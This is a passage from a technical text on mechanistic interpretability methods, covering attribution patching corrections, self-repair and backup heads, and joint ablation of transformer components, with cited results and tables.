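The statistical test then assumes that at least one unchecked component has an effect of at least θ. If the data reject this for every unchecked component, θ is an upper bound, at the chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component the ranking missed. Kramár and colleagues applied the test to everything outside the top 1,024 components. In one case it found the largest missed component fairly early. In another, where the ranking had missed no large component, the bound kept falling as they sampled more subsets.

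Ablating random subsets of components supports a null result much more strongly than a low gradient estimate does, because it uses real interventions. But it assumes that the components' effects roughly add up. Two redundant components violate that assumption, and small random subsets will rarely contain both.

### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang add the next term of the Taylor expansion, ½ δᵀHδ, to the estimate. This takes one additional backward pass and doesn't require the full matrix H. Their reliability score compares that term with the ordinary estimate:

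R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|

A score of 0.1 means that the first omitted term is a tenth of the estimate, and a score near 1 means that this term could cancel or double the estimate. When the estimate is exactly zero, the score is undefined. Zhang and Wang treat it as infinite, so their procedure always flags the component.

They recommend correcting only components with high scores. With a threshold of 0.3, the results were:

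| Model | Components flagged | Fall in median error after correcting them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.9% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.0% | 30.1% |

A median reveals little about a few badly underestimated components, which are the main concern for null results. Another test on Pythia-410M, covering attention heads and MLP neurons, is more useful here. The same threshold flagged 40% of the components but missed 11% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half.

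In the indirect object circuit, attribution patching gave a false negative for head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small. The head's exact effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of all 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. A researcher who kept the top 26 heads, the size of the known circuit, would have left it out. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, high enough to include it.

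The correction can still fail where the readout is very flat. In the attention example, the second term adds 0.032 to the predicted change of 0.008, giving 0.040, but the true change is about 0.75. The reliability score of about 4 still correctly flags the estimate as unreliable. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one gives 0.78. For a flagged component with an estimate near zero, an exact ablation is therefore safer than a single correction.

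A single correction can also overshoot. On indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, it increased the error for the five most important heads from 22% to 47%, whereas five steps reduced the error to 18%. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error only from 53% to 49%.

Zhang and Wang report that their correction also outperformed AtP*, with a median error of 1.0% compared with 2.9% for attention heads in Pythia-410M. This comparison is weak because they wrote their own version of AtP* and describe GradDrop differently from the original. They also patched head outputs, whereas the attention correction in AtP* is for queries and keys.

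A later method, Guided-AP, estimates the errors from a few exact patches. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measured a sample of neurons with large and small estimates, then added the median error to every estimate they hadn't checked. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to exactly patch the neurons with the largest estimates. But because the correction is the same for every unchecked neuron, it can't identify one with an unusually large error.

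In another version, Zhang and colleagues learned a separate correction for each attention head from earlier prompts. These corrections reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but increased it by 52% on indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-7B. They took exact measurements only for the heads with the largest estimates, which were 13% to 18% of heads on the factual task. A head with an estimate near zero on every prompt would probably never be measured exactly. Researchers who want to defend null results should include a random sample of low-ranked components in their exact tests.

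### When the exact ablation is also null

AtP* and the second-order correction are both meant to match the exact effect of patching one component. If that effect is zero because later components compensate, even a perfect estimate will be zero. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that such compensation could cause further false negatives that their evaluation doesn't count.

GradDrop may sometimes reveal such a component, because holding the compensating layer at its clean output lets the direct effect reappear in the estimate. But the next step is to patch the highest-ranked components exactly, and that patch would again show no effect. The researcher could then discard the component as a false positive, even though it does contribute to the output.

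The second-order correction doesn't cover this case either. When two components change together, the Taylor expansion contains an additional term, δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂, for how each change alters the effect of the other. Zhang and Wang omit such terms because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, and correcting the estimate for each head separately gives no information about these pairs.

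## Backup components and self-repair

An attention head can provide most of the support for an answer, yet removing it can have almost no effect because later parts of the network compensate. An ordinary ablation measures only the change that remains after this compensation. To find out what the head contributed in the normal run, a researcher has to measure its output separately.

### Direct and total effect

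The total effect of an ablation is the change in the readout after every later component has recomputed, which is what an ordinary ablation measures. A component's direct effect is what it writes towards the answer itself. Since the final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, a researcher can calculate each component's share of a logit from the normal run alone:

direct effect of A = (A(x) · u) / S

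Here A(x) is the component's output at the token where the model answers, and u is the direction in the residual stream that raises the right answer's logit. S is the final normalisation factor, which measures the stream's overall size. The model divides the stream by S before calculating logits. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) connect the quantity calculated from these three terms to causal inference. It is approximately how much ablating the component would lower the logit if S and all the other components stayed at their normal values.

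Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two effects:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the total change that ablating a head causes in the right answer's logit, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. Decreases are negative. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit and its replacement value adds nothing, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by 0.2, self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network compensated for 60% of the loss.

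Self-repair can also be negative. For a head with a positive direct effect, this means later components did worse without the head. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage.

### Backup heads and negative heads

The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in the indirect object circuit were the first known case of self-repair. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, later measured how much each head contributes to the recovery. They ablated the three name mover heads and calculated every later head's direct effect on the logit difference before the ablation (x) and after it (y). The share of self-repair due to head c is then

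(y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i)

where the sum runs over all the later heads. The two negative name mover heads accounted for 39% of the total.

Negative heads lower the logit of a word that appeared earlier in the text and that earlier layers predict will come next. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. For example, after "All's fair in love and", early layers predict "love" again, and a negative head attends to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the indirect object task, negative heads lower the logit of the correct name in the same way. Without the name movers, the prediction of that name is weaker, so the negative heads suppress it less and part of the logit difference returns.

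Backup heads copy the names they attend to, but they attend less to a name when the name movers have already copied it. Ablating the name movers therefore makes the backup heads attend to that name more. McDougall and colleagues could not fully explain what the backup heads respond to. Removing the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the correct name's logit made little difference to most backup heads, although that part was the obvious candidate.

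The distinction matters for interpreting a null result. In an illustration from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds x to a logit and a later component that depends on it subtracts 0.7x. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the formula gives self-repair of 0.7x, even though nothing has replaced the first component. The small total effect is accurate here, because the first component's net influence in the intact model was only 0.3x. When a backup head takes over, however, the total effect understates what the ablated head was doing in the normal run.

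### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a much larger model, a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with that layer's output on other prompts, and compared the direct effects of all layers before and after.

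In their examples, ablating one attention layer caused a later attention layer to contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Late MLP layers, which lowered the logit of the model's leading answer in the normal run, lowered it less after the ablation.

Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers. Attention layers did more of the compensating when the ablation was early in the network, and MLP layers did more when it was late. At layer 23 of 32, the relationship between the direct effect and the compensation was nearly linear across prompts and accounted for 92% of the variance.

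Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout during training might explain backup heads. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, although it may still encourage self-repair in models that use it. However, they ablated whole layers, which is a large disturbance, and tested only factual recall in one model.

### Single heads on ordinary text

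Rushing and Nanda addressed both limitations by ablating individual heads on ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of The Pile, its training dataset. For each head, they calculated the direct effect on the correct next token's logit, replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and recorded the change in that logit. They measured each logit relative to the average logit because the baseline of a single logit is arbitrary. They repeated the measurements in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B.

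In every model, many later-layer heads had a smaller total effect than expected from their direct effect. Self-repair was incomplete on average, since ablating these heads still caused a small but noticeable drop.

Self-repair was also very noisy. For the same head, it was close to zero on some tokens, while on others it exceeded the head's entire direct effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction. Some heads with substantial direct effects showed no clear relationship between the direct effect and the change in the logit. A head's average self-repair therefore predicts its self-repair on a particular prompt poorly, and researchers can't correct an ablation result by adding a standard percentage.

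**Normalisation.** Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. In this model, the attention and MLP parts of a layer work in parallel, so nothing comes after those heads except the final normalisation. Removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller factor, S′ instead of S, which enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer, the change in the logit is

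Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Normalisation has repaired 0.19 without any other component changing its output.

Rushing and Nanda examined one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the right answer's logit, even though the head had been supporting that answer.

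By one estimate, normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. To make the average usable, values below 0% were counted as 0% and values above 100% as 100%, so the figure is only a rough indication. The paper that gives this estimate also describes it as 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

**MLP neurons.** A few neurons in the final MLP layer often account for a large part of the repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the layer, restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In most of the models they examined, the neurons that compensated most had lowered the right answer's logit in the normal run and lowered it less after the ablation, as in the example with 0.7x.

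The compensating neurons differ from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, on the tokens where one head was repaired most, no neuron was among the ten most active repairers more than 16% of the time. A researcher who identifies these neurons on one prompt therefore can't assume that the same ones respond on the next. About 40% of the neurons in the final layer also changed slightly, and many of those changes cancelled out.

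### Standing opposition

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues for a single explanation, in which the compensating components already oppose the ablated component in the normal run and ablation only releases their opposition.

One ablation can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on, because it shows the response at only one strength of the signal. The experiments therefore used the dose scale described earlier, on which 1 is the upstream component's normal activation and −1 its partner prompt's. The task was to judge whether statements were true or false, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. At each dose, the researchers measured how much each downstream direction supported the right verdict and fitted a line:

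contribution = baseline + γ × dose

A component that switches on would make a steady contribution until the signal became weak enough, and then a larger one. A component that always opposes the signal in proportion to its strength would give a straight line with a negative γ. At negative doses the signal pushes towards the wrong verdict, so a component that opposes it pushes towards the right one.

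Of the 81 directions that the upstream signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at doses between them fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach responded linearly, and all seven slopes were negative.

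*Closed Gates Leak* (2026) describes a similar proportional response between neighbouring layers. It cites earlier research that found that each layer partly cancels what the previous one wrote, and that the correction grows with the size of what was written, with two exceptions among the models.

This is good evidence that some apparent repair is standing opposition, but not that all of it is. The experiments on the larger models used one task, one answer position, and directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. Three of the ten heads in the indirect object circuit didn't fit the pattern. The linear relationship also stops holding when the dose goes well beyond the normal range of activations.

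In the same experiments, normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because removing a signal often makes the residual stream smaller, while replacing it with its opposite need not.

### Self-repair and model size

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found that self-repair decreased with model size on the indirect object task. If it had increased, null results from larger models would be harder to trust. In each of six Pythia models, they selected the heads that copy the right name and ablated enough of them to remove a direct effect of about 0.8 from the logit difference. They then repeated the ablation while freezing selected later heads at their outputs from the normal run.

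| Model | Direct effect removed | Fall in logit difference, nothing frozen | Fall, backup heads frozen | Fall, backup and negative heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

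In the three smallest models, removing the heads slightly raised the logit difference, so an ordinary ablation would have suggested that these heads didn't support the right answer. In Pythia-12B, about two thirds of the removed direct effect reached the output. In Pythia-410M, most of the recovery came from negative heads suppressing less, while in the 1B and 1.4B models it came from other attention heads.

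Gupta and colleagues saw a similar trend when they damaged the heads by storing their weights at lower precision. The share of the lost direct effect that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, and from 41% to 98% between the smallest and largest models in the OPT family. The prompts all came from templates for one task, so the trend may not hold for other behaviour. A larger model may still compensate fully for damage to some heads.

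The results also show why researchers should both add up changes in direct effects and freeze possible backups. In Pythia-12B, the direct effects of the other attention heads rose by only 0.07 in total, but freezing the selected backup heads increased the damage by 0.30. Some of the changes may have cancelled in the sum, and some may have acted through later components.

When one group of heads is frozen, another group can still compensate. In Pythia-1B, the logit difference after ablation was still above normal when only the backup head was frozen, but fell by 0.82 when the negative heads were frozen too. Frozen outputs can also be unsuitable for the ablated network. In Pythia-2.8B, freezing both groups made the logit difference fall by twice the direct effect removed, so the fall can't be attributed only to the ablated heads' own contribution.

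Self-repair can also change during training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applied Rushing and Nanda's measure to one name mover head while fine-tuning a model on the indirect object task. Self-repair of that head increased steadily at first and then changed abruptly. A null result from before fine-tuning may therefore not hold afterwards.

### Interpreting a small total effect

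When ablating a head barely changes the answer, there are three main explanations. The head may have done little in the normal run. It may have done a lot, with other components replacing its contribution after the ablation. Or the ablation may have caused a response that never occurs in a normal run and happens to offset the loss.

The easiest first step is to measure the direct effect in the normal run, because this requires no intervention. If the direct effect is large, the head's output directly supported the answer, and the small total effect needs an explanation. If it is small, the head may have done little, or it may have acted through other components.

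The researcher can then compare the direct effects of later components before and after the ablation. If a head that was nearly inactive begins to promote the same answer, it has probably replaced the ablated component. If a component that opposed the answer now opposes it less, the ablation has reduced opposition rather than triggered a replacement. The researcher can test whether the components that changed caused the recovery by freezing them, which should make the answer worse if they did. Freezing everything downstream, including the normalisation factor, only reproduces the change in the direct effect, so it doesn't show which component compensated.

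These checks can't by themselves distinguish a real backup from an artificial response, because in both cases a later component changes and freezing it makes the ablation more harmful. Comparing ablations that use different values helps. If the recovery appears under zero ablation but not under resampling, the unusual activation probably caused it. For this reason, Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation factor. Running the model on other prompts also helps, because a real backup should sometimes do the same job without any ablation.

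The backup heads in GPT-2 small pass this last test. Rushing and Nanda found that they also copy names in ordinary text with the name movers intact. In another experiment, the backup heads began copying names when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This second result is weaker evidence because the experiment skips all the layers in between, which is itself an unusual intervention.

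Rushing and Nanda suggest that this behaviour could arise if many heads can perform the same task and the earliest one signals that the task is done. If that head is missing, a later head receives no signal and performs the task. They call this account speculative and note that some heads don't seem to be repaired, such as induction heads, which continue repeated sequences by finding what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

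A result in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) appears to contradict that observation. The paper reports ablating the five strongest induction heads in several models, with effects of only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large, and describes these as extreme cases of compensation. But a small effect doesn't show that other heads responded to the ablation. Weaker induction heads may already have been doing the same work in the normal run, which would be overdetermination instead of self-repair. Comparing the direct effects of those heads before and after the ablation would distinguish the two.

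Rushing and Nanda's results are moderately reassuring for circuit analysis. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a head that loses much of its measured effect to self-repair may stay above the threshold. Heads near the threshold are more likely to fall below it. Repair can also be complete on narrow tasks, as it is in the small Pythia models on exactly the kind of task that researchers use to find circuits.

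### Components that work through others

The direct effect is a poor measure of components that mainly supply information to later ones. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. A component's direct effect on the answer is exactly zero at tokens before the final one, because its information can reach the answer only through later attention heads. In the indirect object circuit, the duplicate token heads and S-inhibition heads work through the name movers, so their direct effects show little of their role.

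Rushing and Nanda's formula doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an early head has no direct effect and ablating it lowers the logit by 2. The formula gives self-repair of −2, which correctly indicates downstream breakage. But if another early head supplies the same information after the ablation, the total effect is also zero and the formula gives 0 − 0 = 0. The direct effect, total effect and self-repair would also all be zero for a head that does nothing.

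To detect such a head, the researcher has to measure its effect on the component that uses its information. For an S-inhibition head, this could be the effect on the name mover's attention, as Heimersheim and Nanda suggest. The researcher can first change only what the name mover receives directly from that head, holding everything else at its normal value. In a second experiment, the researcher ablates the head fully and lets the rest of the network respond. If the attention shifts in the first experiment but not in the second, another component upstream of the name mover has probably compensated.

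## Ablating components together

Joint ablation switches off several components at once. It can reveal a dependence that single ablations miss because of overdetermination or backup heads. Each joint ablation is no harder to run than a single one, but there are far more combinations than anyone can test, and removing many components may break the model.

### OR and AND

A component C might read two earlier components, A and B, which are both 1 on a clean prompt and 0 on a corrupted one. C computes A OR B if either is enough to activate it, and A AND B if it needs both.

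A researcher can test A and B by noising, which copies corrupted activations into the clean run, or by denoising, which copies clean activations into the corrupted run. The table gives the value of C in each case. In the last row's rule, C also has a component D as an input, which is likewise 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Rule for C | Clean run | Noise A | Noise A and B | Corrupted run | Denoise A | Denoise A and B |
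|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| At least two of A, B and D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With OR, noising A alone has no effect because B is still 1, while denoising A alone has the full effect. With AND, these two results are swapped. Heimersheim and Nanda associate OR with parallel components, such as backup heads, and AND with components in series, such as a head that depends on an earlier one.

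They illustrate the AND case with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron at that position promotes "Prize" when it receives both words. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising either the head or the neuron breaks the prediction. Denoising the head doesn't restore the prediction, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Denoising the neuron does, because its clean output reflects both words. A null result from denoising an early component is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

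Testing one component at a time in both directions is better than testing in only one direction, but it can still miss a dependence. Under the rule in the last row, noising A leaves two active inputs and denoising A supplies only one, so both experiments give a null result. A's effect appears only when two components are changed together.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise searching for components with clean and corrupted prompts that differ only slightly, partly because this makes denoising more sensitive. If fewer components differ between the prompts, restoring one of them is more likely to recover the clean behavior. But they note that using very similar prompts also makes noising less sensitive, so a null result from noising needs more caution in that case.

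Mueller's advice to activate components as well as ablate them follows the same logic as denoising. The researcher inserts a component's active value on prompts where the component is normally inactive. However, the inserted activation may change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use, so a positive result shows only that the component can affect the output.

### The interaction term

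Let E(A) be the loss of performance from ablating A. The interaction between two components is

I(A, B) = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B)

In the OR case, neither ablation has an effect alone and the joint effect is 1, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. In the AND case, each ablation alone has the full effect of 1, as does the joint ablation, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The interaction is zero when the two effects add up. If E instead measures how much denoising restores, the signs reverse.

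Rearranging the formula gives the effect of ablating B when A is already off:

E(A and B) − E(A) = E(B) + I(A, B)

A component with no effect in the intact model can have a large conditional effect, which is its effect when other components are already ablated. The interaction is the difference between these two effects.

The size of the interaction depends on the readout. In the earlier example of two neurons feeding a component that levels off, the interaction is 0.98 if the researcher reads the component's activation. It is zero if the researcher reads the weighted sum that determines the activation, because the two neurons' effects on that sum add up. A positive interaction can thus arise without any component responding to the loss of another, because contributions that add up may feed into a threshold.

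*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows how this can make patching and ablation disagree. Suppose a model chooses between two answers by the sign of a score. On one prompt, three components each contribute −0.5 to the score, and a constant of 0.5 brings the total to −1. On a second prompt, which calls for the other answer, each component contributes +1.

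Copying any one component's value from the second prompt into the first raises the score from −1 to 0.5 and reverses the decision. Removing any one component raises the score only to −0.5, which leaves the decision unchanged, but removing all three raises it to 0.5 and reverses the decision. Because the contributions add up exactly, recording the score instead of the decision would have shown each component's effect without a joint ablation.

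More generally, if component i contributes cᵢ to the score, then

- patching it changes the score by cᵢ(source prompt) − cᵢ(receiving prompt);
- removing it changes the score by −cᵢ(receiving prompt).

Khemais proves that neither the effect of patching a site nor the effect of ablating it limits the other. A successful patch and an ablation with no effect can both be accurate, because they measure different things. In one of his small trained transformers, patching a single site pushed the score beyond its value on the source prompt, although ablating the same site left most answers correct.

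A joint ablation can also give a null result because the set is incomplete. In Khemais's model, the difference between the two prompts' scores after removing a set of components is whatever the remaining components contribute. If the model still distinguishes the prompts, some of the information lies outside the set, but the components inside it may also be involved.

The additive theory assumes that removing one component leaves the others' contributions unchanged. This assumption fails when an MLP layer takes the output of an ablated head as input. In 39 ablations on small transformers trained for an artificial task, the theory's predictions tended to be worse when these interactions were larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83. A cut-off in interaction size that seemed to clearly separate good predictions from bad in the first 14 ablations did not hold in the other 25, so researchers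 can't use it to decide when an interaction is small enough to ignore.

### Components that seemed dispensable alone

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained ten small transformers to sort lists of numbers. Each had 20 components, 16 attention heads and 4 MLP layers. Ye tested the models on longer lists than they had seen in training and counted an answer as correct only if the entire list was correct. "Gradient bloats" were components whose weights had large gradients but whose ablation had little effect. They ranked at least six places higher by gradient than by the effect of ablation.

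Ablating one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as a 14-fold increase, but that figure is the joint loss divided by the average loss from a single component. Measuring the interaction requires comparing the joint loss with the sum of the single losses.

The paper doesn't state how many components each joint ablation removed. By its counts, 35 heads across the ten models met the definition, an average of 3.5 per model. If the joint ablations removed those heads, the losses from ablating them singly add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss of 43.8 points was about four times as large. The counts leave out MLP layers, so the sum may be somewhat higher. But for the sum to match the joint loss, about 14 of a model's 20 components would have to meet the definition.

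In a separate test, Ye ablated only the top two gradient bloats in each model. Accuracy fell by 25.4 points, whereas two average losses would add up to about 6 points. The drop is again about four times the sum, so the interaction is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

The ten models varied widely. In one, single ablations slightly improved accuracy on average, but the joint ablation removed all 73 points of accuracy. In another, single ablations reduced accuracy by 9 points on average and the joint ablation reduced it by 14, less than twice the average single loss.

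Ye concludes that the components form a redundant circuit in which each compensates for the others. The results also fit contributions that add up until the model makes its first mistake, because one wrong number makes the whole list wrong. Either way, single ablations poorly indicated what the components did together. The joint result suggests that single ablations undervalued the components, although Ye says that gradients overvalue them.

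*The Communication Map of a Transformer* shows more clearly where the interaction comes from by dividing a group of heads into smaller sets. The test prompts contained 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Induction heads let a model predict the copy, so the experiments measured how much lower the loss was on the copy than on the original. An algorithm grouped heads by how well the weights of earlier heads lined up with those of later ones. In GPT-2 small, one group of 30 heads contained the five that behaved most like induction heads.

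The table shows how much of this advantage mean ablation removed, along with the results for five random sets of the same size spread over the same layers.

| Heads ablated in GPT-2 small | Number | Advantage lost | Median of random sets | Highest random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Remaining heads in the group | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
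| Previous-token head and remaining heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one, which gives induction heads the information they need to find an earlier match. Ablating this one alone reduced performance by only 1.9 percentage points, and many researchers would have dropped it from the circuit. But ablating it along with the other 24 heads increased the drop from 13.5 to 72.9 points, a difference of 59.4. The interaction between this head and the other 24 is therefore 72.9 − 1.9 − 13.5 = 57.5 points.

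The most likely explanation is that some of the 24 heads can supply the same information about previous tokens, though the experiment doesn't identify which ones. The 13.5% effect of ablating the 24 heads alone is unremarkable, because ablating one random set of 24 heads caused a loss of 36.1%. The joint effect of 72.9% is far outside the range of the random sets used for comparison with it.

The same group also contains a negative interaction. Ablating the five induction heads alone caused a 60.8% drop, and ablating the other 25 heads alone caused a 72.9% drop. These add up to 133.7%, but ablating the whole group caused a drop of only 94.7%. We would expect this if the induction heads need information from the others, as in the AND case. A researcher who tested only this split would have found the overlap and missed the redundancy among the other 25 heads.

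*Circuit Condensation* ablated edges jointly. The method repeatedly removes edges from a model's circuit and trains a small set of added weights so that the remaining edges reproduce the original outputs. For each finished circuit, the researchers counted the edges that lowered accuracy by at least 5 percentage points when removed alone. The median share of such edges was 15% for indirect object identification, 12% for induction, 4% for subject-verb agreement and 3% for completing Python documentation. For circuits of similar accuracy in the unmodified models, the median was 0%.

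Removing all the edges of a condensed circuit together had a much larger effect. On indirect object identification, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.52, close to the 0.50 expected by chance, whereas removing the same number of random edges left it at 0.98. On induction, accuracy fell from 1.00 to zero, whereas random removal left it at 0.96. The circuits were therefore responsible for almost all of the behaviour, even though most of their edges looked dispensable individually.

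Tests of every pair in 48 of the condensed circuits found interactions in every circuit, but 87% of the strong interactions were negative. The paper attributes this partly to the limited margin between the right and wrong answers, since one ablation can remove most of it and leave little for the next. The method had also pruned the circuits beforehand, which probably removed many redundant edges. The 87% is therefore not a good estimate of how rare redundancy is in ordinary models.

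### Choosing what to combine

The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 481 million sets of five. Testing every pair is feasible in a model of this size, but it would miss a function that three heads can each perform, because ablating any two of them leaves the third working.

Exhaustive tests are possible only for very small circuits, because a circuit with 400 edges would have 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets. *Circuit Condensation* tested every subset of edges in 19 circuits that had at most 13 edges, 5,952 subsets in total. Eleven of the circuits contained no smaller set of edges that could do the task within the allowed loss of accuracy. In the worst of the other eight, 3 of the 12 edges were enough.

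A greedy algorithm such as ACDC leaves earlier deletions in place when it tests later components. If A and B are redundant and it tests A first, it deletes A, then finds that B has become necessary and keeps it. This takes only about one test per component and avoids deleting both. But the result depends on the order, since testing B first would have kept A instead. Comparing circuits from several orders can reveal such substitutes.

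The order can also determine how much a greedy search removes. When *Circuit Condensation* removed edges in random order instead of starting with those with the lowest estimated importance, the median circuit was 50 times larger. When it started with the most important edges, it couldn't remove any.

A researcher who suspects that something compensates for a particular head can keep that head ablated while ablating each of the others in turn. For GPT-2 small, this takes 143 ablations after the first, instead of the 10,296 needed to test every pair of heads. A good starting point is a head with a large direct effect and a small total effect.

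If ablating the head with a larger group produces an effect, the researcher can repeat the test with half the group and keep halving whichever part still produces the effect. Finding one substitute among 24 heads takes about five rounds. If two substitutes are in different halves, ablating the head with either half won't produce the full effect, and the researcher has to go back to the larger group.

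**Random and adversarial masks.** Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, test whole sets of supposedly unimportant parts. They split the weight matrices of a small four-layer language model into simple pieces called subcomponents, about 10,000 of which remained in use. A separate network assigns each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. They then multiply each subcomponent by a mask m, where

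g ≤ m ≤ 1

A subcomponent with importance 1 stays fully on, while one with importance 0 can take any strength from fully off to fully on. Training penalises any change in the model's output under these masks. It also penalises high importance values, so that as few subcomponents as possible count as necessary. On average, 205 subcomponents had an importance above zero at each token.

If a set of components is unimportant, removing any subset of it should leave the output unchanged. This is a stricter requirement than the output staying the same when the whole set is removed at once. Suppose that A raises a logit by 2 and B lowers it by 2. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that only removed the whole set would pass. Removing either one alone changes the logit, so the stricter requirement counts both as important. Joint ablation therefore can't replace single ablations, because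 it can hide effects that they would reveal.

If A and B are redundant, the rule prevents the researcher from calling both unimportant, because one permitted mask would switch both off. But the rule still allows the researcher to count only A as important and leave B off the list, even though B could do the same work. The same can happen in a greedy search.

Testing every permitted mask is impossible, so Bushnaq and colleagues sample some at random and search for others that do as much damage as possible. Random sampling is unlikely to switch off every part of a large redundant set. If ten parts can each do the same job and a mask switches each one off independently with probability one half, all ten will be off in only 1 of 1,024 masks on average. The adversarial search uses gradients to adjust the masks towards greater damage, so it can find much rarer combinations, but it may stall where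 redundancy means that small changes to the mask barely affect the output.

Under random masks, the model's average prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, a modest change given how many parts were partly off. Adversarial masks did far more damage, raising the KL divergence from the original model to 0.83 nats after 20 search steps and 25.3 nats after 160. The claim that the remaining parts were jointly unimportant therefore held fairly well for random combinations but failed for the worst ones.

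Bushnaq and colleagues caution that it may not be desirable to resist such a search completely. With about 9,800 supposedly unimportant parts at a token, an adversary could combine many negligible effects. If each part shifted a logit by 0.001 in the same direction, the total shift would be about 9.8. A failure under adversarial masks shows that the set as a whole matters, but it is poor evidence that any particular part matters.

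### Whether any network would break

Researchers who ablate components together need to compare the chosen set with random sets of the same size, because removing enough of any network will make it fail. If ablating the random sets does little harm, the damage from ablating the chosen set depends on which components it contains, not just on how many.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* made this comparison in six models. In each, the researcher ablated the group with the highest concentration of induction heads, then the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the group.

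| Model | Heads in the group | Loss from the five top induction heads | Loss from the whole group | Median loss from random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

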